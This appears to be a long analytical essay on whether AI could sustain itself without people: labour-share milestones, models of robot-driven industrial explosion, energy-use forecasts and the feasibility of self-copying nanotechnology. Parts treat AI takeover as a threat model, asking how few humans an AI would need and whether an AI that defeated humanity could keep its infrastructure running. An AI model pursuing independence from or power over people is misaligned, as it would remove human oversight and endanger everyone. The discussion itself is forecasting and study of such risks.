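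Lee may also be counting tasks that an AI could drop. Much of the work in a modern economy goes into food, clothing, housing and medicine, most of which an AI wouldn't need if there were no people. But it would need a person or machine at every site it couldn't give up. Suppose it kept 10,000 mines, factories, power stations and depots, each with one person always on duty. A week has 168 hours, so each post would need about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or 42,000 people in all, even if they had almost nothing to do.

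Cotra and Lee also discuss weaker milestones, in which far fewer people could keep AI going. The table is based on the assumptions that 20 million people sustain AI today, that the AI population stays the same size, and that people split the remaining work evenly.

| People still needed | Share of today's human work that machines have taken over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 95% |
| 200,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% |
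| 1,000 | 99.995% |

If machines did 95 to 99% of the work, Lee's figure, between 200,000 and a million people would still be needed. To cut that from 200,000 to a thousand, machines would have to take over 99.5% of the remaining work. The same kind of problem made Waymo's progress hard to predict.

These people's skills matter as well as their number. An AI would find it hard to replace a thousand chip engineers, but almost anyone could replace workers who only had to follow instructions through an earpiece. Cotra asked Lee about the second case, with millions of robots doing most of the physical work, and he didn't find it plausible that the number of people could fall to thousands. He thinks that if AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. If he is right, AI wouldn't stay dependent on a thousand people for long.

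### Beyond self-sufficiency

Cotra has since proposed more demanding milestones in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. They depend on how much an industry's output would fall if people stopped working in it. Modern farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but their output would still fall by 100% without people.

An industry reaches what she calls adequacy when machines alone can produce anything at all, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders a computer.

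For example, suppose an industry makes 100 units a year with people and AI together, and 30 with people alone.

| Output with AI alone | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 10 | Adequacy |
| 40 | Parity |
| 105 | Supremacy |

AI that could make chips without people might still not make enough to sustain itself. Suppose factories add half as many chips each year as already exist, and 9% of existing chips fail each year. If AI alone could run the factories at 10% of their normal output, it would gain 5% and lose 9%, so its stock of chips would shrink. It would need 18% of normal output to stay level and more to grow, unless better software let it run more copies on fewer chips.

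Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chip factories. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, and wouldn't be totally shocked if it has already happened. It would be easy to miss, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it. She thinks parity could take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that.

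By then, she thinks, AI could learn physical skills from far less data than it needs today, and the main remaining work would be building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. This is probably her best answer to Brooks, since an AI that learned from a few examples wouldn't need a huge library of touch recordings. It is a weaker answer to Lee's point about durability, because an AI that learned quickly would still need time to find out whether a new elbow lasted five years. Accelerated wear tests would shorten the wait, but they can miss faults that show up only in normal use.

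### What would both of them accept as evidence?

Asked what to watch over the next two or three years, Lee said he mostly agreed with Cotra about humanoid robots. They would both look at:

- **The number of robots.** Lee said that a rapid rise in numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Shipments have roughly tripled in 2026, which ought to move him somewhat towards Cotra. But he was imagining cheap, reliable robots that did useful work, and most of those sold so far don't.
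- **What the robots can do, especially with their hands.** Cotra wants a graph of how robot hands improve over time. She also wants to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, since that would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. If general-purpose robotics made no progress for a couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.
- **Cost.** IDC's figures for 2025, as CGTN reports them, give $440 million in revenue from about 18,000 humanoids, or roughly $24,000 each. This average combines small robots for research and shows with full-size ones, so a fall could simply mean that companies had sold more small robots.
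- **Repairs.** Shipment figures don't reveal how long a robot works before it breaks. The most useful numbers would be the average hours between repairs in a real factory, and the share of repairs that other robots could do.

Cotra and Lee disagree about robots that don't look like people. Cotra would count any machine that took over work in the AI supply chain towards her forecast, although she accepts that the last few tasks might need humanoids. Lee thinks specialised machines will usually still need a person working beside them, so he would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. If specialised machines took over 95% of the work in chip factories while humanoid sales stalled, each could reasonably think their own forecast was on track.

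## How fast could industry grow if machines built the machines?

If machines eventually took over the last human jobs in mines, factories and power stations, a shortage of workers would no longer limit production, because robots could build factories that make more robots. Most people who expect this kind of industrial explosion think physical output would double every year or two, compared with every few decades now.

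The speed of growth matters for both disputes. If a self-sufficient sector began at a thousandth the size of today's economy and doubled every year, it would match today's economy in ten years. If it doubled every 20 years, reaching that size would take two centuries, and everyone else would have plenty of time to respond.

### AI-directed workers, then robot factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide rapid industrial growth into three stages. The first two could start with machines much like today's, but the last, nanotechnology, needs new kinds of machine. They call the paper a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

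In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It might watch and listen through a worker's phone and give advice on the job. Davidson and Hadshar think this could roughly double what the average manual worker produces. US labourers' hourly pay varies by a factor of two, from $13 to $26, and studies have found that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better planning might then triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could also take up manual work, which might double the number of manual workers. Together, these three changes would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10.

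These factors probably overlap, since top firms may be productive partly because they hire the best workers. A tenfold increase would also take far more steel, electricity and machine time, which advice through a phone can't supply.

In the second stage, robots do the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would initially double about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

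Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note has billions, which must be a mistake.) If all that added value went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for factories running day and night, and for AI managers that might make them two to four times as productive. This reduces the doubling time to a year or less.

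The other method estimates how quickly a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive as the average person would do $240,000 worth of work a year and earn back a price of $100,000 in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made the robot. If that cost is normally spread over ten years, and the robots' earnings have to cover a new factory in one, that part of the price becomes ten times as high. Builders would also have to put up factories in weeks rather than a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

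The two methods agree partly because of these adjustments, and the appendix first estimates a doubling time of one year but ends with "a few years". One to three years is probably a fairer reading of the evidence presented.

They expect growth to speed up later as robots become cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. If robots cost half as much, their numbers can grow twice as fast. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that about nine months. After a little over five years, there would be 512 times as many robots, if supplies of materials and energy kept up.

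### The formula for an industry that copies itself

A short formula can express the same idea. It describes an economy that makes only one product, which serves as its raw material, machines and buildings. Let *Y* be yearly output. Production uses up a fraction *a* of that output as inputs, such as the steel and electricity that go into making more steel. Each unit of yearly output requires *k* units of capital (machines and buildings), so the total capital stock is *kY*. A fraction *d* of this stock wears out each year and needs replacing.

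Whatever remains can become new capital. If output is to grow at a rate *g*, capital has to grow at the same rate, so

$$gkY = Y - aY - dkY$$

Dividing both sides by *kY* gives

$$g = \frac{1-a}{k} - d$$

and output doubles every ln 2 / *g* years. Suppose *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1. Then *g* is about 0.73 a year, and output doubles in about 11 months. The table shows what happens if one of the assumptions changes.

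| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 0.73 | 11 months |
| Wear is twice as fast (*d* = 0.2) | 0.63 | 13 months |
| Inputs use up more output (*a* = 0.6) | 0.57 | 15 months |
| People consume half the surplus | 0.37 | 23 months |
| Production needs twice the capital (*k* = 1.2) | 0.32 | 26 months |

The most important assumption is that machines can do all the work. It isn't in the table because the formula has no term for workers. Today, a company that doubled its factories without finding more staff would leave many of them idle. Once machines can do all the work, that limit disappears, and the growth rate depends mainly on how much capital production needs and how much of the surplus goes into making more capital.

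The formula can also check Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method. Value added per dollar of capital equals (1 − *a*)/*k*, or 0.48 for US manufacturing. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, *g* is 0.38 and output doubles in 1.8 years. Their unadjusted figure of two years is close because they left out both wear and compounding, and the two omissions nearly cancel.

### What changes with 402 industries?

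Building a real factory takes motors, wiring, chemicals and hundreds of other things besides steel, and each comes from an industry with its own machines. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries.

The calculation has the same structure as the formula for one product. Let *x* be a list of every industry's output, and let *A*, *K* and *D* be tables of the inputs, capital and replacement parts that each industry needs from every other industry. If people consume nothing, then

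$$x = Ax + gKx + Dx$$

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow and the mix of industries that achieves it. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), calculates this mix using 398 of the industries. Construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5% of US output, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Most of this economy's output would go into making more factories and machines, so a doubling wouldn't mean that people had twice as many cars or houses.

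Binder adds costs and delays one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, and each row includes the assumptions above it.

| Assumption added | Today's operating hours | Plants staffed day and night | Every hour, with no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy become dearer | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
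| Equipment takes 1 month to enter use, buildings 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The headline result, that industry doubles roughly every year, comes from the upper rows, and the doubling time stays under two years even with construction delays. Binder also estimates a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That is about twice the ten months he gets with free labour and plants staffed day and night, so it seems to leave out the delays. A little over two years is probably more realistic once we include delays, more expensive energy and people consuming part of the output.

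The operating hours also cast doubt on the tenfold gain from AI-directed workers. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, Binder's growth rates imply that running every plant every hour of the week would only about double output. Better-run firms would get more out of each machine-hour, but a tenfold increase would probably also take years of building more machines.

The cost of robots and computing affects the result more than Binder's essay suggests. In his technical tables, making both ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with plants staffed day and night, though he writes that even a tenfold increase wouldn't significantly slow growth. He also assumes that one server with eight AI chips can replace more than a hundred workers. He bases this on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, for which plausible values span a factor of 10,000.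 In a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expected them to fall quickly.

The choice of country matters less. Binder ran a coarser version of the free-labour calculation on 18 rich countries and found broadly similar rates, apart from Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considered unreliable.

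Some of his assumptions are too pessimistic. He assumes companies keep their 2017 production methods, which they chose because labour was expensive and people had to be present. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he argues that with nearly free machine labour they would choose different methods and grow faster, even without new inventions. For example, a factory without people doesn't need a car park.

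### Why would the first doubling take longer?

An economy can't grow at its maximum rate until it has the right mix of industries. The United States makes plenty of consumer goods and services but not much machinery, so at first it would have too few machines for making machines. Companies couldn't save much time by converting existing assets, because many of them are housing.

Binder models this change in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Production of machinery and metals could double within months because it starts from a low level. Energy production would grow most slowly, since the economy already uses a lot of energy and power stations require a lot of capital. If plants ran day and night, owners saved half of output and new equipment took six months to start working, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. If owners saved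 30% and the delay were a year, the first doubling would take almost seven years.

Starting small would delay growth less than you might expect. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national income into a robot-run sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13%, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve years, because by then most of the robot-run sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

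The small number of useful robots in 2026 is a good reason to expect a delay but a weak reason to expect slow growth afterwards. Binder's estimates begin when machines can already do every job. If companies take 20 years to automate the last tasks, at least some of those years should be added to his estimates.

### What if people still have to do some of the work?

Economists who expect slower growth often argue that some jobs will stay with people. Jones and Tonetti model an economy with "weak links", in which every task is essential and total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. For example, a car factory with unlimited robot welders still can't finish a car if nobody installs the brakes.

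In Jones and Tonetti's baseline forecast, automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, although growth eventually explodes. They estimate that machines have historically taken over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, automating 95% of the tasks people still do would take about 150 years. But they used ChatGPT to estimate the rate, and they warn that a better estimate could change their results.

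Binder replies that people who lose their jobs to machines can do the jobs that are left. If people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. In a workforce of 100, five people would do the work that machines couldn't. If the other 95 joined them, 20 times as many people would be doing it.

This assumes that all 95 can do the job. Let *s* be the share of today's work that only people can do, and *m* the share of displaced workers who can move into it. If each unit of output keeps needing the same amount of human work, output can grow by a factor of

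$$1 + \frac{m(1-s)}{s}$$

| Displaced workers who can do the remaining jobs | If people must do 1 task in 20 | If people must do 1 task in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 2.9 times | 10.9 times |
| 1% | 1.2 times | 2.0 times |

Binder's reply is therefore convincing if the remaining jobs are like connecting cables, which many people could learn with an AI giving instructions, but much less so if they depend on the tacit knowledge of chip engineers. The first doubling would take several years, so companies would have time to train people. The scattered tasks that worry Lee would still be hard to staff, because a former accountant, for example, may not want to live at a mine in northern Chile.

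The weak-links argument is strongest against forecasts that growth will continue for many doublings while people remain essential. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts differ from Binder's mainly because they extrapolate from past automation, while Binder assumes AI that can do any human job.

*Explosive growth from substitution* argues that growth took off around 1800 because steam power let the economy escape its dependence on land. Machines might end its dependence on labour in the same way, but labour has far more uses than farmland did, so it may be harder to replace. If machines were already replacing it, workers' share of national income should fall, and it hasn't fallen much so far in the 2020s.

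### Chips, energy and minerals

A model with hundreds of industries can still miss a bottleneck inside one of them. For example, advanced chip factories all need ASML's lithography machines, but Binder's tables group these with many other machines. One reader of his series thought chip production might become the main limit, if not at the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital needed, and that a larger industry could compensate for long delivery times. He also said he hadn't studied this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a larger sector. A small share of total cost is weak evidence against a bottleneck, since production can stop for lack of even a cheap part.

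Energy slows growth considerably in Binder's model. Building the machines for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage, its doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years, not counting construction delays. With nuclear power, it would be 1.4 years. A reader objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. He estimates in his essay that the doubling time without fossil fuels would be closer to two years than one.

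Metals would probably matter less for the first several doublings. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost has a small effect on the total. Binder expects that as companies dig poorer ores, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two or three times as much capital per tonne. Even 20 times as much would slow growth by only about 5%.

But ten doublings would make the economy about a thousand times larger, and copper could then become a serious problem. Below a concentration of roughly 0.1%, most copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder thinks new technology would change production long before shortages stopped growth. He may well be right, but if so, his model, which assumes technology stays fixed, is a better guide to the first few doublings than to the tenth.

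### Would governments allow it, and who would buy the output?

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. A country that banned the robots would fall far behind one that allowed them, and the temptation to allow them would never go away. He thinks somebody would eventually give in, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere.

That last claim seems too strong for the early years. A country without advanced chips and machine tools would have to import them, so the few governments that control their export could delay everyone else. Binder himself mentions that the US government placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Export controls would probably become less effective as other countries built their own suppliers, so this argument supports a delay of years better than a permanent stop.

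Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be "buying a car every other day". The reader argued that if people stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as their demand for more things. Others replied that the owners of automated factories could build for their own purposes, such as an arms race or a vast ideological project, without selling anything to consumers.

People would probably want the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Weak demand would also slow growth less than one might expect. If people consumed 80% of output and new equipment worked immediately, energy production would still double in under six years.

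Demand and regulation are harder to forecast than a steel mill's output because they depend on what people decide. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This seems right, because Binder's tables are good evidence that factories could physically multiply this fast, but they can't show whether people will choose to build them.

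### What do economists expect?

The debate about explosive growth is older than Binder's model. In an interview with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the host of Hear This Idea (2024) defined explosive growth as sustained growth at ten or more times the rates familiar in rich countries. Supporters' main argument by then was that machines might make labour something people could accumulate. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains that twice as many factories and workers can make twice as much and can also support more research, which makes every factory more productive. If factories can build workers, growth can keep accelerating. The main open questions were how strictly governments would regulate AI, which physical bottlenecks would remain, how much superhuman abilities were worth, and how quickly companies would automate.

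Recent forecasts by economists are much lower than Binder's. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Under a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected growth of about 4% a year, which would double the economy in about 18 years.

In the rapid scenario, AI can do many tasks, while Binder assumes it can do all of them. He argues that a forecast of slow growth is really a forecast that full automation won't happen, but an economist could accept full automation and still expect slow growth because of strict regulation or little reinvestment. The survey gives this objection some support, since the experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI.

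The two sides are also measuring different things. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI in an October 2025 podcast that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians use prices to combine goods into one figure, and those prices would change enormously if machines made everything. If factories made a thousand times as many motors at a thousandth of the price, buyers would spend the same total on motors. Physical output could therefore grow much faster than GDP. A 4% forecast is weaker evidence against Binder than it looks, although few of the economists surveyed were probably imagining an economy where motors are nearly free.

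### Will world energy use double within a single year?

Energy use is easier to compare because it is a physical quantity. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked ten superforecasters and eight experts on AI forecasting about several extreme events, including world energy use doubling within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The superforecasters' median for energy use doubling in a single year before 2045 was reportedly 0.35%.

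Many of the superforecasters pointed out that energy use has never grown anywhere near this fast, and doubted that even advanced AI could build power plants and grids quickly enough. A few thought fusion was the only plausible route. The historical record supports the doubts about speed. US energy use has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650, doubling about every 24 years, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*.

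The experts and superforecasters still disagreed when they assumed much faster AI progress. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do everything people can, and expected huge changes in energy use to follow. The superforecasters weren't sure it meant that, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent a doubling even if it did. METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because the group was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

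One commenter from the AI safety community put the probability closer to 50%. The commenter expects self-replicating robots to build solar panels from asteroids. A solar panel on Earth takes one to two years to generate the energy used to make it, but space has about eight times as much sunlight, so a panel there might take only two or three months. The commenter adds that energy use could grow by about 15 orders of magnitude before running out of room in the solar system. That is 50 doublings, so if each took at least a year, the expansion would last at least 50 years.

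This is a good argument that energy use will double within a year at some point, if self-replicating robots get that far. The argument is much weaker for a doubling before 2045, because people or AI would first have to build the robots, mines and factories in space. The panel's energy payback also leaves out the energy needed to build them.

Energy use might not double within a year even if Binder is right. A doubling requires a growth rate of at least 0.69 in his tables. With plants running day and night, more expensive energy and construction delays, he gets a rate of 0.59, which would raise energy use by about 80% in a year. Energy use would more than double only if plants ran without downtime or technology improved. A forecaster could therefore expect an industrial explosion and still give the energy question a low probability.

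Even so, 0.35% looks too low. Suppose there is a 30% chance that machines can do all physical work by the late 2030s, a 30% chance that governments and owners then let industry grow as fast as it can, and a 20% chance that energy use doubles within a year before 2045 if they do. Multiplying these gives 1.8%, about five times the superforecasters' median. These numbers are only illustrative, but a forecast of 0.35% requires being very confident that at least one step will fail.

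Forecasters on the website Metaculus have considered slower growth. In *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%*, they predict the first year in which energy use will be at least 30% above the previous record. By December 2024, 39 forecasters had given a median date of 2082, with a 25% chance that it would happen before the end of 2040. Growth of 30% a year would double energy use in 2.6 years, so these forecasters seem to take an industrial explosion more seriously than the superforecasters did.

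Another question, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024), defines AGI as AI that can do the work people can. In February 2025, 19 forecasters gave a median of 425,000 terawatt-hours a year, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 232,000 to 1.65 million. By November 2025 there were 28 forecasters, and the estimate was almost unchanged at 422,000.

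The world uses roughly 180,000 terawatt-hours a year. If it were still using about that much when AGI arrived, the November estimate would mean growth of 19% a year. If other countries grew as fast as the United States does in Binder's model, with half of output saved and a six-month delay, world energy use would reach about 445,000 terawatt-hours after five years. The two estimates are close, but Binder counts from the moment machines can also do all physical work, which could be years after AGI. If it is years later, the median forecaster on Metaculus expects energy use to grow sooner than Binder's model implies.

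## Could superior intelligence replace existing industry with new technology?

Forecasts of robot factories that double every year or two assume that AI would copy the mines, steelworks and power stations people already have. A superintelligence might not need to copy most of these. If it could invent microscopic machines that make copies of themselves out of common materials, it could build a new industry almost from scratch and would soon stop needing today's power grids, chip factories and workers. Cotra thinks this could happen before robots can run the existing economy.

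The best-known version of this claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, they guess that a superintelligence could work out how to build such machines. They see the problem as mostly one of thinking, and they don't expect the testing to take very long.

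They don't rely on this guess to argue that humanity would lose, and the takeover scenario in their book leaves out any general ability to build things atom by atom. But the guess matters a lot to whether AI would keep depending on human industry. Without machines that can do this, an AI that had defeated humanity would still have to keep the power on by ordinary means.

### Drexler's proposal

The idea goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who argued in *Molecular engineering* (1981) that once people could design proteins, they could use them to build machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. In 1986 he called such a device an assembler and predicted that it could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", according to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*.

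Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. An assembler would work more like an industrial robot, holding a molecule, carrying it to the right spot and making it react only there. With the right instructions, assemblers could also build the parts for more assemblers.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces a letter in which Drexler explains why molecular machines would be so productive. A moving part a millionth the size travels a millionth as far, so at the same speed it completes its movement a million times as often. He expects a factory's output per kilogram to rise by the same factor.

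Drexler later preferred desktop factories to free-roaming microscopic machines. A desktop factory that could copy itself would still multiply, but it would need deliveries of power and chemicals, so people could find it and cut it off more easily.

### What does biology prove?

Living cells show that tiny machines that follow instructions and copy themselves are physically possible. Algae are solar-powered, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and can double in number in less than a day. Like all living cells, they contain ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and assemble proteins to match. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second.

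Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could build things that work much better than living things. Evolution can only make small changes that each help an organism right away, so it often gets stuck with poor designs. For example, a giraffe has a nerve about fifteen feet long that runs from its brain down to its heart and back up to its throat. Proteins mostly hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. Aeroplanes can carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds and fly more than ten times as fast.

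Machines surpass living things in strength, speed and carrying capacity, but they don't come close in self-repair or self-copying, which a replicator needs. In Cotra and Lee, Lee similarly says that nobody is close to knowing how to build a literal bird, with its energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch. Sparrows can also reproduce on a diet of seeds and insects, whereas building an aeroplane takes thousands of suppliers.

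Algae only make more algae. To replace human industry, a replicator would have to make chips and power equipment, or make other machines that could. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that proteins help organisms make materials that aren't protein, such as bone and wood. They think protein machines could therefore build tougher tools, which could build better ones. That may be possible, but no organism has done it, so we can't conclude from biology that the later steps would work.

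Biology also gives no date. Birds showed that flight was possible, and inventors still spent centuries failing to build an aeroplane.

### Doubling times of days

Nanotechnology is the third stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe. They expect robot factories to reach a limit on how fast they can build large objects. Smaller objects are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume (ten times as much for a cube a tenth as wide), so they can take in materials faster for their weight.

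To estimate how fast this stage could go, Davidson and Hadshar look at how fast living things reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that "days or weeks" is a reasonable limit on how fast robots could ever multiply, though they don't predict that anyone will reach it.

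The table shows how long one kilogram of replicators would take to double 40 times and reach a billion tonnes, about half the weight of steel the world makes in a year.

| Doubling time | Comparison | Time to a billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Machines based on Drexler's designs, according to Yudkowsky and Soares | Under 2 days |
| 1 day | Algae | 40 days |
| 6 weeks | Rats | 4.6 years |
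| 1 year | Robot factories | 40 years |

Real growth would slow as replicators ran short of sunlight and materials. Robot factories would also start with far more than a kilogram, so the last row overstates how long they would take. But if replicators doubled every day, they could outgrow human industry within months even if an AI started with almost nothing, so nearly all the delay would come from inventing them.

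The comparison with animals probably makes fast growth look easier than it is. Fruit flies and rats eat food that plants have made, while a replicator that lived on air, rock and sunlight would have to make the equivalent of that food itself. Algae can grow on light and simple chemicals, but they don't have brains.

Forethought also checks the estimate by extrapolating how much cheaper robots get as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar start from about 100,000 humanoids, and there could be a billion times as many if robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. By then, the doubling time would be a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on their middle one, and less than a second on their aggressive one. Nothing as large as a robot could multiply that fast, so the method isn't reliable so far beyond the data.

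Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls growth rates in living things a useful existence proof but weak evidence about AI on their own, since anyone can choose a different comparison. It adds that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how hard nanotechnology would be to develop.

### Drexler against Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. He first objected that an assembler would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and he argued that these fingers would be too fat to fit and that atoms would stick to them.

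Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. A ribosome builds proteins with precision without using them, because it joins ready-made molecules whose atoms are already bonded together. Smalley answered that an assembler would then need tools like enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells. He said enzymes work only in water, where they can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals.

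Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

Drexler was right that the fingers were irrelevant to his design. Smalley's claim about water was too broad, since chemists make many complex molecules without it. In a 2004 letter, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse that claim. Smalley's last objection was harder to answer, because argument alone couldn't settle how many reactions a machine could carry out reliably.

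### Errors and missing experiments

Congress asked the US National Research Council to assess whether manufacturing with self-assembling molecules was technically feasible, and the council's committee decided to also consider more ambitious systems like Drexler's. In its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science. But nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas experimentally, and the committee concluded that it couldn't reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency such systems might achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could carry out experiments.

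Error rates matter because a complex machine gives a factory many chances to make a mistake. If a machine has *N* parts and the chance of misplacing each one is *e*, the chance of building it perfectly is

$$P = (1-e)^N$$

Suppose a replicator has a million parts, any mistake ruins the copy, and each working machine makes one copy per cycle. The number of working machines then grows by a factor of 1 + *P* each cycle, where *P* is the probability that a copy has no mistakes.

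| Chance of misplacing a part | Perfect copies | Cycles needed to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | About 15,000 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 2.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 1.1 |

A tenfold improvement in accuracy turns almost no growth into fast growth. Machines that checked and corrected their work, as living cells do, could tolerate more mistakes. But a million parts is a low number if each part is a single atom, because the motor that turns a bacterium's tail has more atoms than that.

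The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Epoch AI points out that a rocket first reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's analysis. Nobody has built a space elevator. Careful calculations about machines that nobody can yet build are sometimes right, but they can't show how long the engineering will take.

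### What happened when people tried it?

In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration tried to develop Drexler's approach, using diamond for its strength. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reviews what became of the group. It planned to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Almost all its members worked on theory.

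One paper simulated a tool that would leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The best version failed four times out of five, because the atoms came away again with the tool. In a later, more advanced simulation, that version worked every time, and only an experiment could have shown which simulation was right.

The group had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, which gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group in the world had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant surface, so Moriarty's team couldn't have seen whether it had put an atom in the right place. The team moved to silicon and used a fine tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

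titotal guesses that molecular nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. One commenter pointed out that Drexler had chosen diamond as a deliberately difficult test case, so failure with diamond says little about easier materials. titotal also considers DNA more promising, and researchers have already folded it into cubes and tiny flasks. Ten months of experiments by a single team is in any case a small effort by which to judge a whole field.

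Another commenter objected that titotal mostly asks what human researchers could do soon, while Yudkowsky's claim is about superintelligence. titotal does consider advanced AI, but expects slow experiments to limit its progress. People would have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain the equipment. A robotic laboratory could do this work, but somebody would have to build it first, without nanotechnology.

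### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a superintelligence would sometimes have to wait. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse reduces the trip to 1.2 hours, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. More generally, if a fraction *f* of the time goes on something that becomes *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

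$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If a tenth of titotal's 60 years would be unavoidable waiting, an AI that could think infinitely fast would still need six years.

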